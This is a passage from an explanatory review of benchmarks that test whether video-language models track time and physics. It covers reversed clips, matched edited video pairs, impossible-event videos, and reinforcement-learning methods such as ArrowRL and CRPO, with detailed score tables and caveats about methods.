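More reasoning did not help either. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.1% with a budget of 1,024 tokens for reasoning, 59.9% with 8,192 and 58.7% with 24,576. GPT-5 scored 57.8%, 56.1% and 56.4% at low, medium and high effort. Matta and colleagues conclude that reasoning reinforces the models' biases, and the calculation above supports this for GPT-5. Longer reasoning seems to have made it less likely to answer "backward", as its bias rose from about 1.1 at low effort to 1.5 at high effort. It seems to have become no worse at telling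 the directions apart, since its d′ did not fall and may have risen, from about 0.75 to 0.9.

One reversed clip of two men arm-wrestling illustrates how reasoning can reinforce a model's expectation of the usual scene. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, told to reason step by step, described two men mid-struggle, recalled how such matches normally go, found nothing unusual and answered "forward". Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "backward" and, when asked why, pointed out that one man's arm began almost pinned to the desk and then rose. Gemini gave this explanation after answering, so the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, but it does refer to movement in the clip.

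### Reversal in other tasks

A model might fail to name the direction of a clip and still describe correctly what happens in it. AoTBench, by Xue and colleagues, tests both abilities. For the direction task, they joined the forward and reversed copies of a clip into one video, with two seconds of black between them, and asked which part was reversed. Since exactly one part is reversed, a general preference for "forward" doesn't help the model. For the caption task, they used videos whose two directions have different descriptions, such as installing a light bulb and removing it. The model had to choose either the right caption for a video or the forward or reversed copy that matched a caption. The last task consists of 1,800 questions that they selected from existing benchmarks because the questions depend on direction.

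The scores below are percentages for models from 2024 and early 2025.

| AoTBench task | Chance level | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, ReverseFilm clips | 50.0 | 52.8 | 51.4 | 50.0 |
| Direction, UCF101 clips | 50.0 | 54.0 | 52.8 | 51.2–51.6 |
| Choosing the copy for a caption | 50.0 | 56.5 | 60.4 | 52.0–57.2 |
| Choosing the caption for a video | 50.0 | 69.5 | 58.9 | 53.6–66.6 |
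| Selected questions | 39.3 | 67.8 | 57.3 | 44.3–55.9 |

Seven of the eight open models had identical direction scores because they gave the same answer whatever the video showed. GPT-4o did much better when it chose between captions. This may be partly because that task requires a model to identify the order of events but not to judge which order is natural. The layout probably matters too, because GPT-4o lost 13 points on the same videos and captions when it had to compare two copies in one input. The question selection put the small open models at a disadvantage by design. Xue and colleagues had removed the questions that all three of their reference models answered correctly, and those three models are among the eight in the table.

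The forward bias also appears when nobody mentions playback. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) examines 95 reversed clips in the TempCompass benchmark and reports that, for six of seven models, wrong answers fitted the original recording about twice as often as random errors would. When a time-lapse of a building site ran backward, so that the building came apart, the models answered that it was "being constructed".

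Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ArrowGEV*, found something similar when they asked for the time of an event. In a pilot study, they gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a description such as "opening a door" and asked when the event started and ended, first in the original video and then in the reversed one. Reversal turns the opening into a closing, so the described event is no longer in the video. The model still often marked the stretch where the reversed action took place. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and several specially trained models located "person opens the door" in a reversed clip where the person closes it. This may be partly because asking when something happened implies that it did happen, which could lead a model to pick the nearest match.

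### Training for direction

Xue and colleagues tried to correct this insensitivity with ArrowRL, a method of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Rewarding correct answers alone can backfire. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) describes training runs with such rewards in which the model abruptly began to rely on language priors instead of the video. ArrowRL adds a reward for answers that depend on the direction of the clip:

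1. The model gives eight candidate answers to a question about the forward video.
2. It answers the same question once about the reversed video.
3. Each candidate receives a fidelity reward between 0 and 1 for its similarity to a reference answer. A separate language model judges the similarity of free-text answers.
4. Each candidate also receives a reverse reward, which is 1 minus its similarity to the answer about the reversed video.
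5. The total is the fidelity reward plus half the reverse reward. If the answer about the reversed video is already close to the reference answer, direction probably does not matter for this question, and the reverse reward is switched off.
6. Training raises the probability of candidates that score above the average of the eight and lowers the probability of the rest.

In one example, a woman puts cheese on a board. The model described the reversed video as a person picking up a piece of cheese. A candidate description of her "arranging" cheeses received a reverse reward of 0.6, because that word could fit either direction. Another, of her placing a piece on the table, received 0.8. If the two had equal fidelity, the more specific description would score 0.1 higher overall.

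Training used about 1,100 direction questions, 11,800 open questions and 11,700 captions. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on AoTBench before and after training.

| Task | LLaVA-OV-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, ReverseFilm | 50.0 → 54.2 | 50.0 → 69.1 | 50.0 → 51.4 |
| Direction, UCF101 | 51.6 → 57.4 | 51.6 → 72.6 | 51.6 → 54.8 |
| Choosing the copy | 56.3 → 57.9 | 56.3 → 57.1 | 53.4 → 55.6 |
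| Choosing the caption | 62.4 → 66.1 | 62.3 → 68.8 | 66.6 → 69.6 |
| Selected questions | 46.2 → 53.2 | 44.3 → 51.1 | 49.6 → 58.8 |

The large gains in recognising direction did not come from the reverse reward, which Xue and colleagues did not apply to the direction questions. On those, the model was rewarded for choosing the right option. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the reverse reward, its direction score on UCF101 was higher, at 59.2%, but it chose the right caption only 63.7% of the time and answered 52.3% of the selected questions correctly. The reverse reward therefore helped the model describe what happened in a clip, but there is no sign that it helped it judge which direction was natural.

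ArrowGEV applies a similar idea to locating events. An LLM first sorts the events into those that change when the video is reversed, such as opening a door, and those that don't, such as smiling at a laptop. The model is then rewarded for marking different stretches of the original and reversed videos for the first kind of event, and the same stretch for the second. On the Charades-STA benchmark, the share of events where the marked and true intervals overlapped by at least half their combined span rose from 38.7% to 61.6%. The same training without the direction reward reached 58.6%, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning in general.

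Nvidia's open model Cosmos-Reason1 had also been trained to judge direction. According to Matta and colleagues, its developers used reinforcement learning on about 30,000 pairs of forward and reversed clips, and it reportedly scored 60% on their own unpublished test. On AoT-PsyPhyBENCH it scored 52.1%. Unlike most models, it answered "reversed" too often, getting 83% of reversed clips right but only 22% of forward ones. Matta and colleagues suggest that this is because it had seen many reversed clips in training. That can be only part of the explanation, because equal numbers of forward and reversed clips should teach a model to expect both equally often. Its d′ of 0.16 gives little reason to think that it had learned to recognise direction in unfamiliar videos.

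### Physics or a cue for reversal

Video-language models can learn this task, despite the poor results from this kind of training. Han and colleagues combined a video encoder that computes across frames with a connector that keeps every time step, and added direction questions to the training data. Their model scored 98.1% on AoT-PsyPhyBENCH, above the viewers' 89.2%. The same design trained without the direction questions scored 50.7%.

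Some of the direction training questions used clips from Moments in Time, which is also the source of the benchmark, so the model may have benefited from familiar material. But a closely related version scored 95.1% after direction training only on Something-Something v2, a collection of short videos of people handling objects. What it learned from those videos also worked for explosions, falling snow and swimming fish.

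The model may have relied on something other than physics. A model can learn that people rarely walk backward, which is useful but not a physical law. It could also pick up a technical trace of reversal, for example in how video compression blurs moving objects. Testing on a second collection does not rule this out, because reversing a compressed video could leave the same kind of trace in both. The model made only eight errors in 424 videos, so it must have judged many clips correctly that the viewers got wrong. It may have used subtle physical evidence that people missed in their haste, or a signal that people can't see.

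If training on direction taught a general understanding of how events unfold, it should also improve performance on other questions about time. Han and colleagues found that their best model gained 47 points on AoT-PsyPhyBENCH, but gains were at most 6.0 points on the direction part of the VITATECS benchmark and 1.3 points on TVBench. The 16-frame limit may have reduced the model's performance on TVBench's longer videos.

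*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* gives another reason to check where an improvement comes from. Two of its three main training recipes used self-supervised tasks on real videos, such as judging playback direction and putting shuffled segments in order. Without seeing any frames, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 15.0% on a set of video questions before training and between 39.5% and 43.1% after it, depending on the recipe. Part of that rise may come from better-formatted answers. In 38 of 41 comparisons across the models and recipes, frames in the right order had no statistically clear advantage over shuffled ones.

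Two kinds of clip would help to show whether a model has physical knowledge or only detects cues for reversal. The first is real forward footage of unusual behaviour, such as a person walking backward. A model that relies on what usually happens would label it reversed, as people might too, but one that uses physical evidence could detect that it runs forward from how the person's weight shifts or how dust rises from the ground. The second is an impossible event that runs forward, such as a solid object passing through a wall. A model that has learned only to detect reversal would have no basis for flagging it.

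## Edited videos and matched pairs

Playing a clip backward changes every movement in it. Researchers can also change one aspect of the scene and leave the rest alone, for example by swapping two steps of a recipe, mirroring the picture so that a car drives left instead of right, or cutting out a few seconds. If they then ask the same question about the original and the edited clip, a model that relies on the usual scene will tend to give the same answer for both.

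### The arithmetic of pairs

When the two videos in a pair require opposite answers, a model that always answers "yes" gets 50% of the individual questions right but none of the pairs. Random yes-or-no answers get 25% of the pairs right. Some tests ask two questions about each video and require all four answers to be right, which random answers achieve 6.25% of the time.

If a is the share of single questions that a model answers correctly and p is its pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gets exactly one video right is

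h = 2(a − p).

On DyBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026, scored 82.2% on single questions and 71.7% on pairs, so it got only one of the two videos right in 21.0% of pairs and neither in 7.3%. GPT-5.1 scored 63.7% and 44.9%, so it got only one right in 37.6% of pairs and neither in 17.5%. A model that ignores the edit gets only one video in a pair right, but so does a model that follows both videos and makes a mistake on one.

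### Four benchmarks

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs drawn from existing footage. Most of the pairs in *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) were filmed for the benchmark. Du and colleagues made the pairs in DyBench by editing. *What's the Catch?* (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, 2026) tests whether models detect a swap of two neighbouring images in a sequence. Its benchmark, TimeCatch, scores each sequence separately, so its figures are not comparable with the pair scores in the table. All scores are percentages.

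| Benchmark | Size | What must be right | Chance level | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Video Pairs | 55,000 questions | One question on both videos | 25 | 92.9 | 40.2 (best open model, June 2025) |
| TimeBlind | 600 sets of two videos and two questions | Both questions on both videos | 6.3 | 98.2 | 48.2 (Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025) |
| DyBench | 1,507 pairs | One question on both videos | 13.3 | – | 71.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026) |
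| TimeCatch | 6,889 image sequences | One yes-or-no question | 50 | 75.0–91.7 | 57.4 (best of five small open models) |

Minimal Video Pairs covers first-person recordings, footage of robots and films from research on intuitive physics. Software matched the videos, according to *Leaderboard*, a public ranking run by Meta's AI research group, FAIR. The best open model got 40.2% of the pairs right. It could have answered as many as 70.1% of the single questions correctly, if it got one video right in every pair it failed, so a benchmark that reported only single answers could make it look much stronger.

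TimeBlind is much smaller, but people checked every item. In one type of item, a girl walking in a park speeds up in one video and slows down in the other, and the two questions ask whether she speeds up and whether she slows down. GPT-5 drafted the descriptions and questions. Two annotators then reviewed each item independently, and Li and colleagues kept it only if both approved every part. People filmed 57.7% of the videos; another 24.0% came from the internet and 18.3% from simulations.

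The two questions can identify a model that answers as if the girl speeds up in both videos. Such a model gets both questions right for one video and both wrong for the other, so it gets 50% of videos fully right but never answers the same question correctly for both videos. LLaVA-Video-7B, a small open model, showed a weaker form of this pattern. It got both questions right for 34.8% of videos, but got the same question right for both videos only 18.1% of the time. Guessing would give 25% on each measure. Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.0% and 60.2% on the same measures, so it distinguished the videos much more often.

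GPT-5 came close to Gemini 3 Pro overall, with 46.3% of sets fully right. Both were better at recognising single events (49.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 58.3% for GPT-5) than at judging properties such as speed and force (37.3% and 32.4%). The models received one frame per second in this test, which makes it hard to tell a person shaking a cup from a person holding it still. But more frames or more reasoning helped little, and GPT-5 gained only 3.3 points.

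Scores on TimeBlind also depend on how researchers run the models. Du and colleagues gave each model 32 frames per video and obtained 45.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 27.0% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's score is 19 points below the published score of the older GPT-5. The settings probably explain part of that gap, so small differences between models tested by different teams mean little.

### What DyBench separates

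DyBench has three parts, which use different edits. The table gives the pair accuracy for each part in per cent. The last column gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B after the training described below.

| Part | Edit | Chance level | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | Clip played backward | 11.1 | 92.3 | 66.0 | 70.8 | 81.5 |
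| Direction of movement | Picture mirrored, sometimes also reversed | 6.3 | 36.8 | 9.6 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Order of two events | Same segments joined in either order | 25.0 | 84.3 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 70.5 |
| All | | 13.3 | 71.7 | 44.9 | 50.4 | 58.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified most reversible actions in both directions. DyBench tests only whether a model can tell what happens in the clip, which is easier than judging whether the clip runs forward or backward.

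The models did worst on direction, where expectations about the usual scene help least, since a car is about as likely to drive left as right. GPT-5.1 got only 31.2% of the individual questions about direction right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Filling in the usual scene therefore probably doesn't explain most of these errors. The models may have trouble tracking position across frames, or the questions may be unclear when the camera keeps a moving object in the middle of the picture.

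The difference between scores on original and edited clips is better evidence that models rely on the usual scene. GPT-5.1 scored 76.7% on the original videos and averaged 63.7% over both halves, so it must have scored 50.7% on the edited ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.3% on the originals and 76.1% on the edited videos. Models that rely on the normal course of events would show such a gap, but it could also arise if the edits made the action harder to recognise.

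Static shortcuts explain little of the success on DyBench. Shuffling the frames reduced the trained model to chance level and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's pair accuracy from 71.7% to 7.7%. Gemini scored 6.8% with a single frame and 6.1% with no video. These below-chance scores suggest that it tends to give both clips in a pair the same answer when it cannot tell them apart.

### Swapping two neighbouring images

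TimeCatch makes a smaller edit than any of these. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas took sequences of four to eight images from driving footage, competitive diving and two sets of animated collisions. They swapped two neighbouring images in some sequences and asked models whether a swap had occurred. As a control, they replaced one image with random noise. They removed images that barely differed from their neighbours, since nobody could notice a swap between those.

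The five models, all small and open, scored close to 50% on the swaps, and the best result was 57.4%. On the noise control, they scored as high as 99.6%. People judged the swaps correctly 75.0% to 91.7% of the time, depending on the source of the images, with 72 sequences sampled from each source. The control shows that some of the models could examine every image and report a problem. But it is easier than the swaps, as Hradil and Sánchez Villegas acknowledge, because an image of pure noise is much more conspicuous than two images in the wrong order.

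A model that always gave the same answer would also score 50% here, and the results for locating a swap suggest such a bias. When told that a swap had occurred and asked where, Qwen3-VL-8B strongly favoured the second position, wherever the swap was. Rewording the question hardly helped, and longer reasoning raised scores on some sources and lowered them on others. Qwen3-VL-32B detected swaps better than the smaller models in its family, so the near-chance results of models with about eight billion parameters may not hold for the far larger commercial models.

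### Training with altered copies

Du and colleagues also used altered videos to train models, in a method called Counterfactual Relational Policy Optimization (CRPO). A language model first read each training question and its correct answer, without seeing the video, and judged whether mirroring or reversing the video would change the answer. For example, reversal should change the answer to "Is the drawer opening or closing?" but not to "What colour is the drawer?"

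The model in training then gave eight answers about the original video and eight about an altered copy. On the original, it earned credit for correct answers. On the copy, it earned credit for giving a different answer if the alteration mattered, and for keeping the original answer if it did not. Nobody had to label the altered copies.

A bonus links the two groups of answers. Let c be 1 for a correct answer about the original and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 for an answer about the copy that changes or stays the same as it should. If C and B are the averages of c and b over the eight answers in each group, the rewards are

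original: c(1 + 0.3B)

copy: 0.5b(1 + 0.3C),

leaving aside a separate reward for using the required answer format. A model that says "opening" about both versions of an opening drawer earns 1 for each answer about the original and nothing for the copy. A model that always follows the drawer earns 1.3 and 0.65.

Training on the answers about the altered copy avoids a weakness that Du and colleagues identify in methods such as ArrowRL, which use the copy only to adjust the rewards for answers about the original video. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and each correct one gets a bonus of 0.3, raising its reward from 1 to 1.3, while the wrong answers stay at 0. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the rewards become +1 and −1 with or without the bonus. This problem arises when all correct answers get the same bonus, as in multiple-choice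 questions. It applies less to free descriptions, where the bonus can vary between answers.

With CRPO, pair accuracy on DyBench rose from 50.4% to 58.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 45.4% to 54.8% for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. Only part of the gain came from the altered copies. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data took the smaller model to 48.2%, and to 50.2% when it generated twice as many answers per question to match CRPO. The new method therefore accounts for 4.6 points of the smaller model's 9.4-point gain.

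The part of DyBench about the order of two events is the fairest test of what the models learned, because CRPO's training never included rearranged segments. With CRPO, Qwen3-VL-8B improved on this part from 59.7% to 70.5%, compared with 66.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It also improved on TimeBlind, from 27.8% to 36.0%, so the benefit extends to pairs that people filmed separately. On direction of movement it gained only 1.6 points, even though its training included mirrored videos. The reward may be too vague for that task, because when the car in the mirrored copy drives right instead of left, the model gets the same reward for answering "up" as for "right".

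### Edits that contradict the usual story

REVEAL, a benchmark by Sethuraman and colleagues, includes videos edited to contradict a familiar sequence. In one test, they rearranged the steps of cooking videos, so that a dish might be served before it was cooked, and asked models which action came first, which came last or what the whole order was. They asked the same questions about completely black videos and unrelated recordings, where the correct response was to say that the video was blank or that the action did not appear.

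The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the share of errors, across all three kinds of video, in which the answer followed the recipe's usual order.

| | Rearranged steps | Black video | Unrelated video | Errors that followed the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 9.3 | 72.4 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.5 | 56.8 | 27.8 | 56.3 |
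| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 69.7 |

Across the six models tested, between 56% and 70% of errors followed the recipe. This is strong evidence that the errors are not random, but weaker evidence that expectation overrides what a model sees. The figure includes errors on the black videos, which show no events, so a model that answers has little but the recipe to rely on. The videos with rearranged steps directly test the conflict between the usual order and the order shown, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on those more than two-thirds of the time.

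In a second test, Sethuraman and colleagues altered recordings of everyday household activities. The spatial alterations were inserted objects, colour changes and visual noise, and the temporal ones were shuffled frames, mixed scenes and cuts of several seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91.3% of the spatial alterations but only 30.6% of the temporal ones, while people caught 93% of the spatial and 97% of the temporal. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B caught 56.2% of the spatial alterations, up from 19.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but both models caught just under 3% of the temporal ones.

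Several things besides expectation could contribute to this large contrast. Noise or a strange colour is visible in a single frame, while a cut is visible only by comparing frames. Cuts are also normal in edited film, so a model might detect one without classifying it as odd. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, and partial or poorly supported detections counted as correct. The models also received different amounts of video, with the Gemini models taking it in at a set frame rate, GPT-5-nano receiving 75 frames and the open models receiving 64.

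The third kind of edit removed a meaningful action and presented the rest as a complete video. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right sequence from four options for 70% of these videos, against 82% for people. When it wrote its own summary, it avoided adding the missing action only 38% of the time, against 78% for people. The gap between the two formats suggests that a model can often recognise what a video contains and still insert the expected step when it writes freely. People also found the written task somewhat harder, so some of the inserted steps may not be specific to models.

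Sethuraman and colleagues list further limits. This last test used only 100 videos, and the results have no confidence intervals, so differences of a few points may be chance. Most of the tests have no text-only comparison, and the temporal tests have no single-frame comparison. Five students supplied all the human scores, working on subsets of the material. These limits are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 31% against 97%, but they make the ranking of the models uncertain.

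### Still images and measurements

If models had trouble only with following time, they should cope well with unusual still images. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CounterCount* with 554 pairs of generated pictures. One picture in each pair shows something normal, and the other shows the same thing with the wrong number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Models choose the number of parts from four options.

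Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these scores use the majority vote of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. The models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on altered pictures. Random errors would have landed on that number about a third of the time, since it was one of three wrong options.

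Models were more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one. They gave the usual number of parts for 64% to 67% of pictures with parts removed, and for 22% to 36% of pictures with parts added. Models made a similar mistake in REVEAL, where they filled in actions that had been edited out.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested what triggers the usual answer. Calling a parrot an "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the word alone is not responsible. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the animal contributes to the error. Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts added 4.3 points, and letting four of them reason at length added 3.8. In 14 open models, strengthening the internal connections to the relevant part of the picture added 3.3 points on average,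 so those models had not been making full use of the information they had. These gains are small beside the 42-point fall, and the 3.3-point gain is a best case because the researchers chose the most successful of 12 settings for each model.

*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests measurement with 3,355 questions about 569 videos. Each question gives one true quantity in words. For a video of a billiard table, that might be the width of the balls, 57.4 mm. If a ball is 40 pixels wide in the picture and travels 400 pixels in a second, it covers ten times its own width, so its speed is 57.4 cm per second.

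The score gives partial credit for inexact answers. Each answer earns the percentage of ten error limits that it meets, and the limits range from less than 50% to less than 5%. An answer that is 22% off meets six limits and earns 60%. GPT-5.1 scored 53.1 on this scale, close to the human score of 55.6.

QuantiPhy's "counterfactual" test leaves the video unchanged and multiplies the quantity stated in the question by some factor, so the correct answer changes in proportion. If the balls' width is given as 574 mm, the correct speed for the ball in the example is 574 cm per second. GPT-5.1 scored 56.1 with the normal input, 39.0 without the video and 15.4 with the rescaled quantity. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.9, 46.1 and 29.9. Both models therefore gained something from the video, but sensible guesses about typical sizes and speeds could account for much of their normal score.

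Li, Xiang and colleagues conclude that the answers stay close to familiar magnitudes regardless of the values given in the question. In one of their examples, however, GPT-5.1 was told that a car was 5,670 metres long, did consistent arithmetic with that figure and still ended up with an extreme error. Using an absurd number and getting a wrong answer is a different failure from ignoring the number, and the average score does not separate the two. In their examples with falling objects, which are closer to pattern completion, GPT-5.1 often gave an acceleration near the standard value for gravity even when the movement in the video implied a different one.

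CounterCount and QuantiPhy together make it unlikely that models rely on the usual answer only because they handle time poorly. The problem also appears with still pictures, which have no sequence of frames to follow.

### Other causes of a wrong answer

A model can fail on an edited clip because it did not detect the relevant detail. It may have received too few frames, or the object may have been too small. If it cannot name the separate events, its failure to put them in order doesn't show whether it assumed the usual order.

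The edit itself may also mislead the model. Joining two segments creates an abrupt jump, and mirroring a street scene turns the lettering on its signs backward. In DyBench's questions on the order of events, both versions contain a join, so a model cannot use it to tell which answer is right. In the reversed clips, only one version has been altered. TimeBlind's filmed pairs avoid the problem. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.2% on TimeBlind, so models also fail on footage with few such artefacts.

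An unclear question can produce the same result. A model asked to describe a video is not obviously being asked to mention that several seconds are missing. Human participants in TimeCatch missed up to a quarter of the answers on one source of images, so some of those swaps may have left a sequence that looked natural.

To help separate these causes, researchers could cut a cooking video at the same points as the rearranged version, rejoin the pieces in their original order, and test the model on both versions. If the model fails on both, the cuts or the question probably caused the failure. If it fails only on the rearranged version, and can name each step when shown it alone, it is most likely relying on the usual recipe.

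## Videos of physically impossible events

A ball that rolls straight through a brick breaks a law of nature, whereas a rearranged recipe breaks only a custom, since a cook could serve a dish before cooking it. Infants of two and a half months look longer at an event much like the ball passing through the brick, and adults almost always notice it.

### How researchers make the clips

Nobody can film an impossible event, so researchers have to manufacture it, and each method has its own risks.

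A physics simulator gives the most control. For *InPhyRe Discovers*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) used one to compute collisions, changed the objects' speed or direction at the moment of contact, and rendered the resulting paths as video. They know exactly which law each clip breaks, but their coloured cubes and spheres look nothing like everyday footage. Game engines produce more lifelike scenes. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made *IntPhys 2* with Unreal Engine, which supplied realistic shadows, lighting and backgrounds, but a model may still attribute a strange event to the software.

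AI video generators often break physical laws without being asked to, and Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected such mistakes in *TRAVL*. The clips can look much like real footage. But researchers have little control over which law the generator breaks, and a model being tested may flag a clip because of flicker or warped shapes, without following the event.

In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) edited real footage by reordering frames or erasing objects, and used a generator for changes that editing could not achieve. Cuts and patched areas can show that a clip was edited, just as flicker shows that one was generated.

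### IntPhys 2

IntPhys 2 tests four principles. Permanence means that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight, and immutability means that they keep their shape and structure. Continuity means that objects move smoothly through space and time, and solidity means that one object cannot pass through another. In every scene, something goes out of sight for a while, for example behind a rising sheet or a turning cup, or because the camera moves away and comes back.

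In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick obstacle on it. The scene has four versions:

| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick on the path | Possible | Impossible |
| Clear path | Impossible | Possible |

Each row and each column contains one possible and one impossible clip. A model that reacts only to the brick, or only to the bend in the ball's path, will therefore be right half the time. To do better, it has to combine the two. The design also controls for the look of the footage, since the same engine renders all four clips with the same objects and background.

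The first IntPhys, released by Riochet and colleagues in 2018, used the same sets of four in much plainer scenes. It hid objects behind simple walls, which looked so artificial that they made the task harder for people. V-JEPA, judged by its prediction errors, later scored 98% on it. Video-language models scored much lower, with Gemini 1.5 Pro at 55.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 56.4%, where chance is 50%. GRASP, a 2023 benchmark by Jassim and colleagues, tested multimodal language models directly on intuitive physics. IntPhys 2 hides objects for longer than either benchmark, so it demands more short-term memory.

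The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 1,012 clips of the main set and on 344 held-out clips.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Whole main set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.2 | 97.8 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.7 | 54.8 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7 | 53.0 | 52.7 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 51.0 | 53.3 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 49.1 |

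The main-set scores overstate the models' ability because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times, with different prompts and frame counts, and kept the best result in each column. The best of a dozen random-guessing runs would typically score about 52.6% on the whole set, so the last two models show no sign of ability. On the held-out set, where each model had one run, random guessing would usually score within three points of 50%. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash scored clearly above that range, and only by a small margin.

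The models' answers were also unstable. Bordes and colleagues rendered five simple scenes three times each, with differences as slight as the shape of a cloud, and found that such details could change a model's answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when it had to answer "yes" or "no" than when it had to answer 1 or 0. Most models got worse when given more frames.

Humans had a somewhat easier test than the models. Three people rated each clip, and the majority answer counted. Before starting, they watched ten clips of physically possible events, which showed them what was normal in these simulated scenes. The models could not take in ten extra videos, so they received written instructions instead. This difference cannot plausibly explain the 36-point gap on the held-out set.

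Meta FAIR's public leaderboard uses the held-out set. The organisers keep the answers private, so developers must submit a model's responses to get a score. This also makes a high score less likely to come from training on the answers. The models in the table date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the scores are not current.

### Impossible Videos and ImplausiBench

Impossible Videos, a 2025 benchmark by Bai, Ci and Shou, uses generated clips of events that defy physics, biology or social norms. Motamed and colleagues gave its multiple-choice physics questions to two language models without the videos. GPT-4o answered 51.2% correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 46% correctly. Each question has five options, so guessing would give 20%.

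Motamed and colleagues attribute this result to the question format. Each question offers one plausible answer and four implausible ones, and its wording hints that something implausible happened. This explains only part of the result, because a model that ruled out the plausible answer and guessed among the rest would score 25%, which is lower than the models scored. The wording or position of the remaining options must also have helped them choose.

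The ImplausiBench benchmark starts from 150 real clips. For each one, a video generator was given the first frame and a caption, and was rerun until its output showed something clearly impossible. The real and generated clips share one question with seven options: three possible outcomes, three impossible ones and "none of the above". The right answer depends on which clip the model is shown.

They then tested the questions on language models without the videos and rewrote the options whenever a model beat chance. In the final version, GPT-4o scored 22.0% on questions about impossible clips and 21.3% on those about real clips, against a chance level of 14.3%. Some clues may remain, although a model could reach 16.7% by guessing among the options other than "none of the above", if that option is never correct.

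For the main results, each model answered an open question about whether the events in a clip follow physics or are implausible, and why. People watched the clip and judged whether the answer described it correctly. The table gives the percentage of answers they accepted. As a second measure, GPT-4o matched each answer to one of the seven options, with instructions to be strict.

| Model | Impossible clips | Real clips |
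|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18.7 | 96.7 |
| InternVideo2.5 | 12.7 | 92.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 3.3 | 98.7 |

LLaVA-NeXT's scores are nearly what a model would get by calling every clip real. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly explained the violation in two-fifths of the impossible clips. People accepted all of its answers about real clips, so it was not simply calling every clip impossible. The stricter GPT-4o judge accepted only 29.3% of its answers on impossible clips, partly because it marked an answer wrong if it left out an important detail.

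### PriorPair and expected events that fail to happen

A clip in ImplausiBench can differ greatly from the original after the first frame. Zhao and colleagues aimed for closer matches in PriorPair, a set of 828 pairs of short clips, of which they kept 168 for testing. Each pair has one clip that shows the expected event and one that contradicts expectations.

In about three-quarters of the test pairs, the second clip shows something impossible. For example, a vase shatters before it falls, a campfire burns underwater, or a ball vanishes behind an obstacle. The model has to decide whether each clip is physically valid. In the other pairs, both clips are possible, but the expected outcome happens in only one. In the other clip, a ball might roll towards some dominoes and miss them, or a hammer might hit a pane of glass without breaking it. For these pairs, the model has to decide whether the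 expected event took place.

Gemini 2.5 Flash got 32.7% of the pairs right and GPT-4o got 31.0%, where chance is 25%. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, got 22.0%. Seven other open models scored below 14% because they gave both clips the verdict that fits the ordinary one. InternVL2.5-8B, for example, judged 98.8% of the ordinary clips correctly but only 13.1% of the impossible ones. Performance also varied with the type of violation. GPT-4o got eight of ten pairs right when an object changed its identity, such as a dog turning into a sheep, but none of nine when something appeared or disappeared.

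Zhao and colleagues attribute the errors to "semantic prior dominance", meaning that the model's expectations override the visual evidence it has. In one of their examples, dominoes fall although the ball never touches them, and GPT-4o's explanation is that the ball transferred its kinetic energy to them. In another, the open model VideoLLaMA3 describes a collision that did not occur, yet correctly identifies the gap between the ball and the dominoes when asked about a single frame.

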